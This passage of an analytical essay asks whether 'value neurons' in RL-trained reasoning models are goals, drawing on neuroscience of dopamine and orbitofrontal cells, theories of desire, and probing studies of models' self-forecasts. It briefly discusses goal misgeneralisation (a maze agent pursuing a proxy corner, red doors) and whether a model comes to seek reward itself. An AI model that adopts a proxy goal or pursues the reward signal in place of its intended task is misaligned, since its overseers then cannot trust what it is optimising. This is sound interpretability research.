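| Training reward | 10 for reaching the cheese | 1 if the check accepts the answer |
| Estimate of future reward | Not examined | What a probe reads from value neurons |
| Representation of the target | Maps of the cheese's location | Not identified |
| Disposition to pursue it | Going to the cheese, in most mazes | Checking, repairing, starting again |

The reward and the disposition differ in the maze, because the mouse went to a corner that never earned it a reward by itself. The representation and the disposition also differ, because the mouse sometimes ignored a place that the researchers had marked on the map, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

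Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations. That is fair if it means that the network uses them to reach a target, but the edit probably did not change what the mouse was after. The channels map where the cheese is, and such a map should change when the cheese moves, so it has the direction of fit of a belief. A hungry person who is told that the bread is in the other cupboard will go there, but will be no more or less hungry than before. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues took the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, while adding it did not make the mouse any keener to reach the cheese. One would expect these results if the difference encoded a perception of the cheese rather than a desire for it, since strengthening a desire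 should have had more effect.

In their work on value neurons, Xu and colleagues found an estimate of success but no representation of a target to go with it. The maze experiments did not measure any estimate of success, but they identified a target and redirected behaviour by moving it.

### Wanting as a kind of valuation

The best argument for the goal reading is that a separate desire may be unnecessary, because in animals a learned estimate of value already does the work of wanting. Steven Byrnes gives a simple model of this in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*. One part of the brain proposes a thought or an action. Another rates the proposal with a learned value function, and a third amplifies proposals with high ratings and suppresses those with low ones. In his example, you walk past an alley and remember that there is a new ice-cream shop down it. The thought is a good one, so dopamine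 strengthens it. The next time you pass, it comes to mind more readily and competes more strongly with whatever else you were thinking. Nothing in the model stores a desire for ice cream apart from these ratings and their effects. (Byrnes added a note in January 2023 that the article has important errors, mostly in how it maps the picture onto brain anatomy, but he still stands by much of the picture.)

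If wanting works like this, it consists of an estimate that determines which proposals win, so it is misleading to say that a value function "only" estimates. In Jiang and colleagues' steering experiments, a high value made Qwen3-8B persist with an approach and a low value made it turn back, which looks rather like amplification and suppression. But the comparison depends on where the signal sits. Byrnes's value function sits between the proposal and the choice, and nobody has yet shown that value neurons do.

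Schroeder's theory of desire seems even more favourable at first. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sorts naturalistic theories by whether they take the essence of desire to be action, pleasure or reward-based learning, and his own theory is of the last kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Schroeder treats desire as a natural kind, as a chemist treats water. He looks for the one thing in the brain that causes the actions, pleasures and shifts of attention we associate with desire, finds the reward system, and identifies desire with that. On this theory, a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way, which is an awkward consequence in general but an advantage for a defender of goals in language models.

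But the theory comes in two versions, because reward can mean what one gets (Arpaly and Schroeder) or what one expects (Pober). Pober gives the example of Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, his mouth waters, and he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Homer did not desire the Milky Way, because it did not reward him when he ate it. (He may have desired a certain taste and falsely believed that the bar would provide it.) On Pober's theory he desired it and was disappointed, which is surely how most people would describe it. Pober's main argument is that a desire has to exist before the action it causes, while the response to a reward comes only after the action. State value is an expected reward, so a defender of the goal reading needs Pober's version.

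Both versions tie desire to learning, which makes them hard to apply to a reasoning model. In RLVR, a checking program supplies the reward, and a training algorithm outside the model changes the weights. Value neurons may have no part in this. When training ends, the weights stop changing, so the kind of learning that Schroeder and Pober have in mind also stops. A defender could say that a model also learns within a single solution, as it reads its own work, and that its dopamine neurons drive this learning. That is possible, but the correlation between a dopamine neuron's activity and changes in value does not establish it.

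### Evaluating without pursuing

Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze project, argued in 2022 that reward is not what reinforcement-learning agents optimise for. *Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises his view that reward shapes an agent's dispositions and that the agent need not seek reward.

RLVR shows how this could happen. When the check accepts an attempt, training makes the choices in that attempt more likely. If the model succeeded because it checked its algebra, it will tend to do so more often. It will think more about reward only if it was already thinking about reward and those thoughts contributed to its choices. Reward also cannot separate things that always occur together in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to go to doors or to red things,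 since both earn the same reward. The mouse that heads for the empty corner seems to be a real case of this. So a signal that correlates with reward, in a model trained on reward, is weak evidence that the model has reward as its goal.

Turner's argument applies only to the claim that the model's goal is the reward itself. It doesn't rule out a model that has learned to pursue correct answers. The argument is also weaker for language models than for mice in mazes. A language model has been trained on text about tests, scores and graders before RLVR begins, so it may already have thoughts about passing the check that RLVR can strengthen.

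*Two notions of a goal* objects that reward is still a goal in one sense. The post distinguishes target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from success metrics, which it uses to learn which states to pursue. Eating an ice cream is a target state, and the value that the brain's reward signal conveys is a success metric. The post argues that an agent that never stops learning must treat reward as something to optimise, because it has to weigh pursuing its present targets against looking for better ones. This is plausible for animals. But the post also says that an agent whose training has ended has fixed basic targets and only pursues them, and a reasoning model in ordinary use is such an agent.

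A simpler objection to the goal reading, which does not depend on any view of reward, is that an agent's network can contain an accurate running estimate of reward without using it to choose actions. A chess commentator can correctly put White's chances at 30% without affecting how White plays. The value estimators that engineers build into reinforcement-learning agents can work the same way. In proximal policy optimisation, the method behind the maze network, the training algorithm uses the estimator's output to update the policy that chooses actions, but the policy does not have to use that output when it acts.

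Suppose White can now hear the commentator's figure through an earpiece and starts looking for a draw when it drops. The figure has become part of how White pursues the best available result, even though the commentator may not care who wins. Value neurons could likewise be part of a goal, even if their evaluation is not itself a desire, as long as the rest of the model uses that evaluation to get the outcome.

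### Four conditions for a value signal

No set of conditions would satisfy all of these philosophers, and those who think desire requires pleasure will want more than the four below. But a signal that met all four would be hard to dismiss as comparable to the examples of the spectator, the thermostat or the nervous tennis player.

1. The signal compares options. State value rates only the text so far, which is the same for every possible next token. In a language model, though, the next state is simply the present text s with a token a added. Without discounting, this gives Q(s, a) = V(s + a), so the values of the possible next states rank the tokens. A model could use this ranking if it estimated the values of continuations before writing them, or if it wrote out several approaches and weighed them. A fixed threshold would not be enough. A model that abandons every approach rated below 0.3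 will abandon one rated 0.25 even when all the alternatives are at 0.1, and a model that compares will stay with it. The published curves for value neurons each follow a single solution, so they show no comparison.

2. The comparison affects what the model selects, and in the right direction. If the signal rates one option more highly and everything else the model knows stays the same, the model should become more likely to take that option. The commentator without an earpiece fails this condition because White cannot hear the figure. The tennis player fails it because the expectation of a bad outcome makes that outcome more likely. The collapse in accuracy after zeroing shows that the coordinates matter to the model, but says little about whether the model prefers options with higher values.

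3. The signal changes when the model's aim changes. Suppose a teacher asks for a proof with one subtle mistake, for students to find. If the model adopts this aim, a signal that belongs to its goal should rise once the mistake is in place. A signal that falls at that point is tracking correctness, whatever the model is trying to do. (A model might instead have a fixed goal of writing correct proofs, but then one would expect it to resist the request.) Similarly, if the maze network had an estimate that belonged to its goal, the estimate should rise as the mouse approached the empty corner, in those mazes where it was heading there.

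4. The signal plays the same role across tasks. If each kind of problem had its own signal, and each signal set off its own habit, the model would be a collection of thermostats. Xu and colleagues find value neurons on benchmarks for mathematics, science questions, programming and following instructions. In one layer of the 14-billion-parameter model, the neurons they identify from three different benchmarks overlap more than chance would give. This is encouraging for the goal reading, but a general sense of how hard a problem is would produce the same overlap. The effects of ablation are less uniform. The layer 2 ablation that halved the smaller model's score on MATH500 raised its score on one test of factual recall by 3.6 points and lowered it on another by 3.0. Factual questions have right answers too, so a general goal of answering correctly ought to cover them. Perhaps an answer of a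 few words is over before a running estimate can make any difference. Even a signal that worked only on long problems could belong to a goal, since a chess program plays nothing but chess and still chooses its moves in order to win. The goal would just be narrower, something like finishing a derivation correctly.

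## Are value neurons like the reward neurons of animal brains?

Researchers have found brain cells in monkeys that come close to meeting the first two of these conditions. The cells' activity reflects how much the animal values an option, and electrical stimulation among them changes its choices. Other cells respond when a reward is better or worse than expected, and stimulating them makes rats learn. Xu and colleagues named "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" after these two groups of cells.

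### Surprise in the midbrain

Dopamine neurons have their cell bodies in the midbrain and release dopamine in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. *Predictive Reward Signal of Dopamine Neurons* (Schultz, 1998) reviewed recordings from single cells in monkeys that were learning or performing simple tasks. Researchers first looked for links with movement, because people with Parkinson's disease lose these cells, but found no clear ones. The cells responded to rewards instead. About 75% fired briefly when a monkey touched a hidden piece of food, while only 14% fired at something unpleasant, such as a puff of air on the hand.

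The response depended on what the monkey had reason to expect. An unannounced drop of juice produced a burst of firing. Once a light reliably came before the juice, the cells fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice then didn't come, firing fell below its normal rate when the juice was due. When the experimenters delayed the juice by half a second or a second, firing dipped at the usual time and rose when the juice arrived. Schultz sums this up as the reward that occurred minus the reward predicted. As *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* recounts, the pattern closely matched the TD error of reinforcement learning, and in the mid-1990s researchers proposed that the brain performs a form of the same computation.

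The experimenters had identified these cells by their unusually long electrical impulses and low firing rate, so the link with reward was a separate finding. Xu and colleagues instead selected coordinates for their link to changes in state value. They split each solution into paragraphs and estimated the state value at the end of each one by having the model finish the problem several times from there. They then trained a probe to predict the change in value over each paragraph, and called the coordinates with the most weight in that probe "dopamine neurons". This method of selection builds in some relation to TD errors. The result is not simply circular, though, because they evaluated the probe on problems it had not seen in training. The 1,517th coordinate of layer 5 was also among the top 50 in its layer when they repeated the search on a second mathematics benchmark.

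A monkey's dopamine neurons keep firing at their normal rate when a reward arrives as expected, which is much of the evidence that they encode a prediction error rather than the reward itself. The probe results don't test for this, because Xu and colleagues trained and evaluated the dopamine probe only on paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3. The probe could do well by distinguishing large gains from large losses, whatever the coordinates did when nothing surprising happened. The published curves of the 1,517th coordinate do settle during predictable stretches, but they cover only a few solutions. Even on the selected paragraphs, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured changes averaged 0.28 across the layers of the seven-billion-parameter model, where 1 would be a perfect match.

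The model also never receives its reward while solving a problem, because the check runs after it stops writing. A coordinate can respond when the model's chance of success changes, as the monkey's cells respond to the light, but nothing in these experiments corresponds to the juice arriving or failing to arrive.

### What a reward is worth to the monkey

Many cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, distinguish one food or drink from another, which the dopamine neurons in these recordings did not. In one experiment, monkeys preferred raisin to apple and apple to cereal, choosing the preferred food at least 90% of the time. One cell fired while a monkey waited for apple when the other food in the session was cereal, but not when it was raisin. Of 65 cells that distinguished between the foods, 40 fired differently depending on the other food, and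 13 of those fired more for whichever food the monkey liked less.

These cells undercut part of the contrast with language models, since experimenters classified them by what they responded to, much as a probe selects coordinates. But they had a measure of worth that came from the animal's own behaviour. Later experiments made that measure exact by offering monkeys two juices in varying amounts. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, model such choices as

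P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A)),

where q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (A further term allows for the order in which the juices appear.) The monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens when

q_B / q_A = exp(−a₀ / a₁).

If a₀ is −2.2 and a₁ is 2, this ratio is 3, so one drop of A is worth three drops of B to this monkey. Some orbitofrontal cells track the value of one of the offered juices, and others track the value of the juice the monkey chooses. A cell of the second kind should fire about equally for one drop of A and three drops of B, even though they differ in taste and volume. The signal also does not depend on whether a juice appears on the left or right.

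The difference from a language model's value neurons is easiest to see if we write the value of an option as

V = p × u,

where p is the chance of getting the outcome and u is what the outcome is worth to whoever gets it. In the juice experiments, a monkey that completes the trial gets what it chose, so p stays close to 1 and the experimenters vary u. Xu and colleagues do the reverse, since u is 1 for every correct answer and only p varies. Their value neurons could therefore be estimates of p with no connection to any preference, and the data would look the same.

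Suppose a model had a 0.8 chance of solving each of two problems, one in geometry and one in algebra, and reliably chose the geometry problem when it could. Both problems would have the same state value, but a preference signal should be higher for geometry and should fall if the model stopped preferring it. Some orbitofrontal cells in monkeys behave similarly, in that they stop responding to a food once the monkey has eaten its fill of it. Devaluation tests are designed to detect this kind of change. Nobody has offered a model such a choice while recording from its value neurons.

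### Changing the choice with a current

Recordings alone could not show that monkeys use these values to choose. Stimulating the cells could test this, but the cells for juice A lie among those for juice B, so a current activates both. A team that included Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa solved this problem by using the cells' adaptation to the range of values on offer. If A varies from 0 to 10 units of value in a session and B only from 0 to 4, both groups of cells use roughly the same span of firing rates, so the same increase in firing represents more value for A than for B. A current that excites both groups equally should therefore push the monkey towards whichever juice has the wider range. Across 96 sessions at 50 microamperes, choices shifted in that direction, with a correlation of at least 0.34.

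Ballesta and colleagues recount that a current of 125 microamperes made choices more erratic when applied during the second of two offers, when the monkey can compare them. But a current that strong could also affect nearby nerve fibres that connect other parts of the brain, which makes the result harder to interpret. Their 2022 experiments therefore used only 5 to 15 microamperes. This weaker current still made choices less consistent when applied during the second offer, but not during the first. It did not change the rate of exchange between the juices, and the monkeys neither made more errors nor took longer to respond. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the comparison of values but left the values intact.

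Setting value neurons to zero is more like applying the strong current, because many kinds of damage could produce its large effect. The published work on value neurons has no equivalent of the 50-microampere result, in which raising a signal moved choices in a direction the experimenters could predict from what the signal meant.

Xu and colleagues' search shows that dopamine neurons carry information useful for choosing between continuations. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3% when a program used these neurons to score four continuations at each paragraph and kept the best, compared with 66.1% when it picked one at random. But the program made these choices, so the result doesn't show how the model itself decides. Similarly, an experimenter could read a monkey's orbitofrontal cells and press the lever that gets it better juice without learning how the monkey decides.

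### Teaching a rat with dopamine

Some of the evidence that dopamine signals cause learning comes from an effect called blocking. If a tone already predicts sugar water and a light is then added to the tone, rats learn little about the light, because the sugar is no surprise. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested rats whose dopamine neurons could be activated with a laser. The researchers switched the laser on as the expected sugar arrived, to imitate the missing surprise. When the light later appeared alone, these rats spent more time at the sugar port on the first trial than two control groups did. One control group had received the laser at other times, and the other lacked the protein that makes the neurons respond to the laser. Over all three test trials, the difference between the groups fell just short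 of statistical significance.

Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the laser had simply made the sugar more attractive. They paired the laser with one of two flavours that rats liked equally, and the rats' preference did not change. In a second experiment, they replaced the sugar with water. Control rats soon responded less to the tone, while rats that received the laser with the water largely kept going to the port. A day later, with no laser, the rats that had received it still reached the port faster than the control rats, but stayed no longer.

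*Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* reports that dopamine signals in mice reflected the predicted value before an outcome and the prediction error after it, and that learning depended only on the later signal.

A reasoning model's dopamine neurons cannot teach the model while it is solving a problem, because its weights are fixed. Forcing the 1,517th coordinate up during one solution would leave the model unchanged for the next, whereas the rats behaved differently a day later. The coordinate could influence what the model writes later in the same solution, but it would then be guiding the model's choices rather than teaching it. Even during RLVR, when the weights do change, the standard training algorithms do not read any TD error from the model's hidden state.

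### Disputes about dopamine

Neuroscientists disagree about what animals learn from dopamine signals. A rat that goes to a food port when a light comes on may have learned that the light is good, or only that sugar follows it. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned how events were related. The rats learned which event followed which, even when neither was rewarding, but the cues gained no value of their own. Other results favour the older view that dopamine gives cues value. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that, within 20 to 25 repetitions, came to prefer an image followed by juice and dopamine stimulation to one followed by juice alone. Dopamine may support both kinds of learning. But if animals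 mainly use it to learn what follows what, a close match between a model's coordinates and real dopamine neurons would fit the idea that the coordinates are learned predictions at least as well as the idea that they are goals.

When a rat runs a familiar route to a familiar reward, dopamine in its striatum often rises steadily along the way, a pattern called a ramp. On the simplest version of the error theory, a fully predictable reward should produce no error. Some researchers therefore think that the ramp represents value itself and keeps the animal going. Others reply that an error can also ramp if the estimate of value rises more and more steeply. If the estimates at four points are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, then the changes between them, ignoring discounting, are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Experimenters have tried to distinguish these explanations by suddenly moving mice forward in a virtual corridor.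 A value signal should jump and stay high, while a signal of change in value should spike and then fall back. Dopamine mostly spiked and fell back. In language models, a curve that rises as a solution improves could likewise reflect either value or error, so a coordinate called a "dopamine neuron" might in fact track value.

The psychologist Kent Berridge separates liking, the pleasure of a reward, from wanting, the pull towards it, and argues that dopamine mainly produces wanting. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will not seek food and can starve beside it, yet they lick their lips as usual when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Byrnes also gives dopamine a role in wanting, since in his account it strengthens highly rated thoughts. If Berridge is right, a signal that predicts reward, a motive to pursue it and enjoyment of it can occur separately, even in an animal capable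 of all three. The phrase "reward subsystem" suggests all three, but the probes of Xu and colleagues measure only the predictive signal.

The deficits of animals without dopamine also suggest caution in interpreting ablation. Schultz argues that a faulty reward signal does not easily explain most of these deficits. In his view, the brain also needs a steady background level of dopamine to work normally, and the brief bursts that carry information about reward are a separate function. On this account, removing the whole dopamine system mostly shows the effects of losing that background level, even though the system certainly carries a reward signal.

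### A comparison of roles

Xu and colleagues limit their analogy to computational role, and write that it guides future experiments "without establishing a biological correspondence". A brain and a computer program can both calculate a TD error, so their physical differences don't rule out such an analogy. It is still uncertain whether the role is the same. A model's coordinates carry information about its chance of success and about changes in that chance, so it is reasonable to suppose that the model uses them as animals use value and prediction error. Biologists were once at a similar stage with the orbitofrontal cortex. They reported in 2006 that its cells encode the value of juices on offer, but they didn't show until 2020 that raising those values with an electric current changes which juice a monkey picks.

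## Can a model predict its own success without having success as a goal?

A monkey learns what a juice is worth by drinking it, but a language model could learn to estimate success from text in which people solve problems or fail to. If learning from such text can produce signals like value neurons, finding those signals in a model is not evidence that the model has a goal.

### Self-assessment in text predictors

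Language models could judge their own answers before there were reasoning models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all of them had learned only to predict text, and none had been rewarded for being right. Each model answered a question, then saw the question again with its own answer and was asked whether the answer was true or false. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to "true". With no examples in the prompt, this probability was typically near 50%. With twenty examples, the probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, so about 70% of the answers rated at 70% were right. Answers rated above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers in general.

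Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate whether they know the answer to a question before proposing one. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the whole model to predict what proportion were correct. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUC of 0.864. (Here, AUC is the chance that a question the model usually gets right receives a higher estimate than one it usually gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5.) Although it was trained to make these estimates only on trivia, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but just 0.624 on GSM8K word problems.

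The estimate also responded to new information. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the estimate was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On maths problems, good hints raised the estimate more than misleading ones, and hints copied from other problems lowered it.

This training rewarded accurate forecasts, so correctly predicting failure scored as well as correctly predicting success. A system can therefore estimate its own success, and revise the estimate sensibly, without any training that favours success. Because the training changed the model's weights, it only shows what a text predictor can readily learn. The true-or-false experiment needed no extra training, so it is better evidence of what the model had already learned.

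### Hard for anyone, or hard for this model?

A model could forecast its results quite well just by recognising questions that are hard for almost everyone. To test how much a model's estimates of success reflected its own knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design trained on different text. On questions that only model A got right, A's average estimate was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B got right, A's was 41% and B's was 48%. Each model therefore gave higher estimates for the questions it alone got right, but only by about six points. A model that judged its own knowledge well would have shown a much larger gap.

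In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether the hidden states of six models, without retraining, could predict which questions the models would answer correctly. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each trivia question, then averaged these states separately for the questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and a new question is scored by how far its hidden state lies along it. For comparison, they trained a classifier using only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by another company's model. The table gives the range of AUCs across the six models when both methods were trained only on trivia.

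| Test questions | Hidden state | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier did better than the hidden-state probe for five of the six models, so much of what makes success predictable is already in the wording of the question. The probe did better on other kinds of fact, which suggests that the hidden state also contains information about what the model knows. But neither method carried over to GSM8K. A probe trained on GSM8K can still predict success there, so the information is present, but the models don't seem to have a single signal of likely success that covers both recalling a fact and working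 through a problem. That counts against a general goal of answering correctly, though not against a narrower one that concerns derivations.

The questions with extreme scores suggest that the direction may track how much text the model has read about someone, though the researchers picked these few cases by hand. For one model, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. When models replied that they did not know, the question usually had a very low score. The question about the writer A. A. Milne scored high even though the model put his birth ten years too late, perhaps because his name is famous.

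*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared how hard math problems are for people with how hard they are for the model. The study used about 4,000 competition problems, with human difficulty measured from students' results, and had each model attempt every problem several times. Linear probes on the hidden state before the answer began predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. A base model learns from text that people wrote, so one would expect it to learn what people find hard.

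Some of this gap may be noise, because the students' measure draws on large numbers of test-takers, while the researchers had only five attempts per problem for one model, GPT-OSS-20B. But the gap was also wide for two smaller models with fifty attempts each. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, and the correlation with its success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40, though with few failures left there was also less to predict. Even then, the probe for the model's success predicted its failures better than the students' results did, so some of the information is about this particular model.

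A forecast can be specific to one model without requiring a goal, or even a representation of the model itself. The model's hidden state contains more recalled facts when a question mentions a person who appeared thousands of times in its training data than when the name is new. A probe can learn to tell these cases apart, and its forecasts will then be more accurate for this model than for any other, because other models were trained on different text.

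### Forecasts in the middle of a solution

Value neurons also track a solution as it develops, which familiarity with the question cannot explain. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, using the intermediate answers a reasoning model reaches before its final one. They split each chain of reasoning where the model changed course with words such as "wait" or "alternatively", had another model grade the answer in each piece, and trained probes to predict whether that answer was correct from the hidden state at the end of the piece. AUCs were mostly above 0.7, and exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Many of the best probes were linear.

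In one eight-billion-parameter model, a probe could also predict whether the next answer would be right before the model had written it. The probe was right about 65% of the time a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, 69% halfway through, and 79% at the end. Most of the early signal could come from the difficulty of the problem, which is the same throughout. The last ten percentage points came mainly as the model approached the answer, so they more likely depend on the model's working.

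Five of the six models had not been through RLVR themselves. They had learned by imitation, predicting the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compared one of these five with a model from the same family that had no such training, and the probe did much worse on the second model. If imitation caused the difference, then training on text full of checking and correcting can strengthen a model's signal of correctness without rewarding it for correct answers. But the second model also wrote much shorter solutions, so the difference may have another cause. The imitated text also came from a model that did earn rewards, so the imitators may have learned some habits that originally served a goal.

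A probe that predicts success may be detecting work the model has already done rather than a forecast. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took hidden states from worked solutions and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. Some of these states made the model answer correctly. Linear probes identified those states with an average AUC of 0.84 in one model and 0.80 in another, over 25 tasks. The simplest explanation is that the useful states already contained the answer or a large part of it. A probe that detects such states would predict success even if nothing in the model represented its chances of succeeding. But this explanation can't be complete, because a probe trained on one task usually did better than chance on another, where the answers have nothing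 in common.

In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states from different correct solutions to the same problem. Similarity, where 1 means that two states point in the same direction, was about 0.4 during the reasoning and 0.84 just before the final answer, because all the solutions were about to give the same answer. A probe trained on other attempts at the same problem could detect this convergence instead of a sign of success. This is unlikely to explain value neurons, because Xu and colleagues sampled one attempt per problem.

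A probe that seems to detect expected success might also be detecting progress through a solution. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2026) divided chains of reasoning into ten equal parts and trained probes to identify which part a token came from. The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and did worse on chains longer than any in their training. The researchers note that the probes may rely on little more than the token's position and the usual length of a chain. A progress signal rises in both correct and wrong solutions, since both reach an end. In a set of problems where long solutions usually fail, it would also predict failure.

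### How predicting text could teach a model about success

Suppose many pages in the training text consist of a student's solution followed by a mark, "correct" or "incorrect". The model predicts the mark best when the probability it gives "correct" matches how often solutions like this one are correct. That probability depends on how hard the problem is, whether the student seems to know the subject, and whether each line follows from the one before. Because these factors also affect what the student writes next, a model that has computed them can use them to predict the solution before it reaches the mark.

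This estimate of the student's success is also an estimate of the model's own success, because a base model writes by sampling from its own predictions. The probability it assigns to a continuation of someone else's text is also the probability that it will write that continuation itself.

RLVR should affect a signal the model uses to pursue success differently from one left over from pretraining. For example, a base model might correctly complete a certain half-finished solution only 20% of the time, because solutions of that kind usually fail in ordinary text. After RLVR, the model might succeed 70% of the time. A signal left over from pretraining would still predict failure, while a signal the model uses to pursue success should have risen. The published probes cannot distinguish these cases, because the researchers train a new probe on each model's own results. Even if the signal had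 not changed, the new probe would learn to associate it with a 70% success rate.

### Value neurons before RLVR

If the signal comes from learning to predict text, a base model should already have it. Xu and colleagues trained value probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and on two models that other researchers had trained from it using different versions of RLVR. The table shows how much the probes' top-ranked coordinates overlap, measured as for the next-token probe and averaged over layers 2 to 4.

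| Share of coordinates kept | Chance | Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | Base and PPO-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.723 | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.429 | 0.408 | 0.362 |
| 2% | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.310 | 0.235 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.236 |

When only the top 1% remain, the base model's overlap with its two descendants is 0.283 and 0.290, more than fifty times the overlap expected by chance, so RLVR probably did not create the signal from nothing. The last column shows that the two RLVR-trained models resemble each other less than either resembles the base. We would expect the opposite if RLVR had built a reward system that the base model lacked.

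Each version of RLVR kept about 16 of the base model's 36 top coordinates. If the two sets were independent, the trained models would have about seven of these coordinates in common (36 × 16/36 × 16/36). They actually share about 14 top coordinates. Perhaps a stable core survives any further training, or perhaps both versions of RLVR added some of the same new coordinates.

RLVR may not have replaced the other 20, because two probes trained on the same model might disagree about as much. The overlap might also be too high if it partly reflects the size of the coordinates.

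Even a perfect overlap would show only that the signal is in the same place, not that it still does the same thing. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a case in which further training apparently gave an old signal a new use. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, with a reasoning model trained from it to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They fed both models the same chains of reasoning and recorded the hidden states roughly ten tokens before each point where the reasoning backtracked. For each model, they then subtracted the average hidden state across the full chains from the average of the recorded states.

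The two resulting directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding either direction to the base model did not have this effect. The direction worked not just by directly making the word "wait" more likely at the output, so it presumably represents something more abstract, such as doubt about the last step, though the researchers have not identified what. It is present through much of the text and doesn't reliably predict where the model will turn back, so it is at most part of the mechanism.

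RLVR could have done the same with value neurons, taking an estimate that the base model used to predict text and connecting it to decisions about whether to continue. The signal's origin in the base model therefore doesn't count against interpreting it as part of a goal. But imitation was enough to make the new connection in Ward and colleagues' case, so a new use doesn't prove that the model has a new goal.

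### The argument from optimal policies

The formula for an ideal policy that motivated Xu and colleagues' search can also seem to make every capable model a goal-seeker. It comes from a version of reinforcement learning in which an agent chooses the probability π(a) of each possible next token a so as to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a).

Here Q(a) is again the expected result after writing a, and the part with τ is a bonus for keeping the choice varied. To find the maximum, set the derivative for each π(a) to zero, with a constant μ that enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one:

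Q(a) − τ log π(a) − τ − μ = 0.

Since τ + μ is the same for every token, we can call it V and rearrange:

log π(a) = (Q(a) − V) / τ.

The probabilities add up to one only if V = τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ). Putting this solution back into the quantity that the agent maximises gives exactly V, so V is the value of being in state s. (It includes the bonus for variety, so it is not quite a probability of success.)

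Comparing two tokens a and b shows what V contributes to the choice:

log π(a) − log π(b) = (Q(a) − Q(b)) / τ.

V has cancelled, so it cannot make one token more likely than another. If τ is 0.1 and the only two tokens have Q values of 0.8 and 0.6, then V is about 0.81 and the agent picks the better token 88% of the time. If both Q values increase by 0.1, V also increases by 0.1, but the 88% does not change.

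The argument for a goal runs in the opposite direction. Language models choose tokens by a formula of just this shape, so perhaps every model is pursuing some reward, which we could recover from its probabilities. This is true, but it is true of anything. Take any policy π that gives every token some probability, and define the reward for each token as

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s).

Suppose that V is zero in every state. Then Q(s, a), the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, equals τ log π(a | s). The formula for V gives τ log Σ π(a | s) = τ log 1 = 0, as supposed. Putting Q and V into the formula for the best policy gives π. Any policy π is therefore optimal for the reward τ log π(a | s).

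A weighted coin that lands heads 70% of the time is optimal in this sense, with τ = 1, if the reward is −0.36 for heads and −1.20 for tails, but nobody would conclude that the coin is trying to land heads. Similarly, a model that drops minus signs is optimal for a reward that favours dropping them, and a base model is optimal for a reward that favours writing like a base model.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove something more general. We can choose any function v(s) we like, and the policy will be optimal, with v as its value function, for the reward

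r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ v(s + a),

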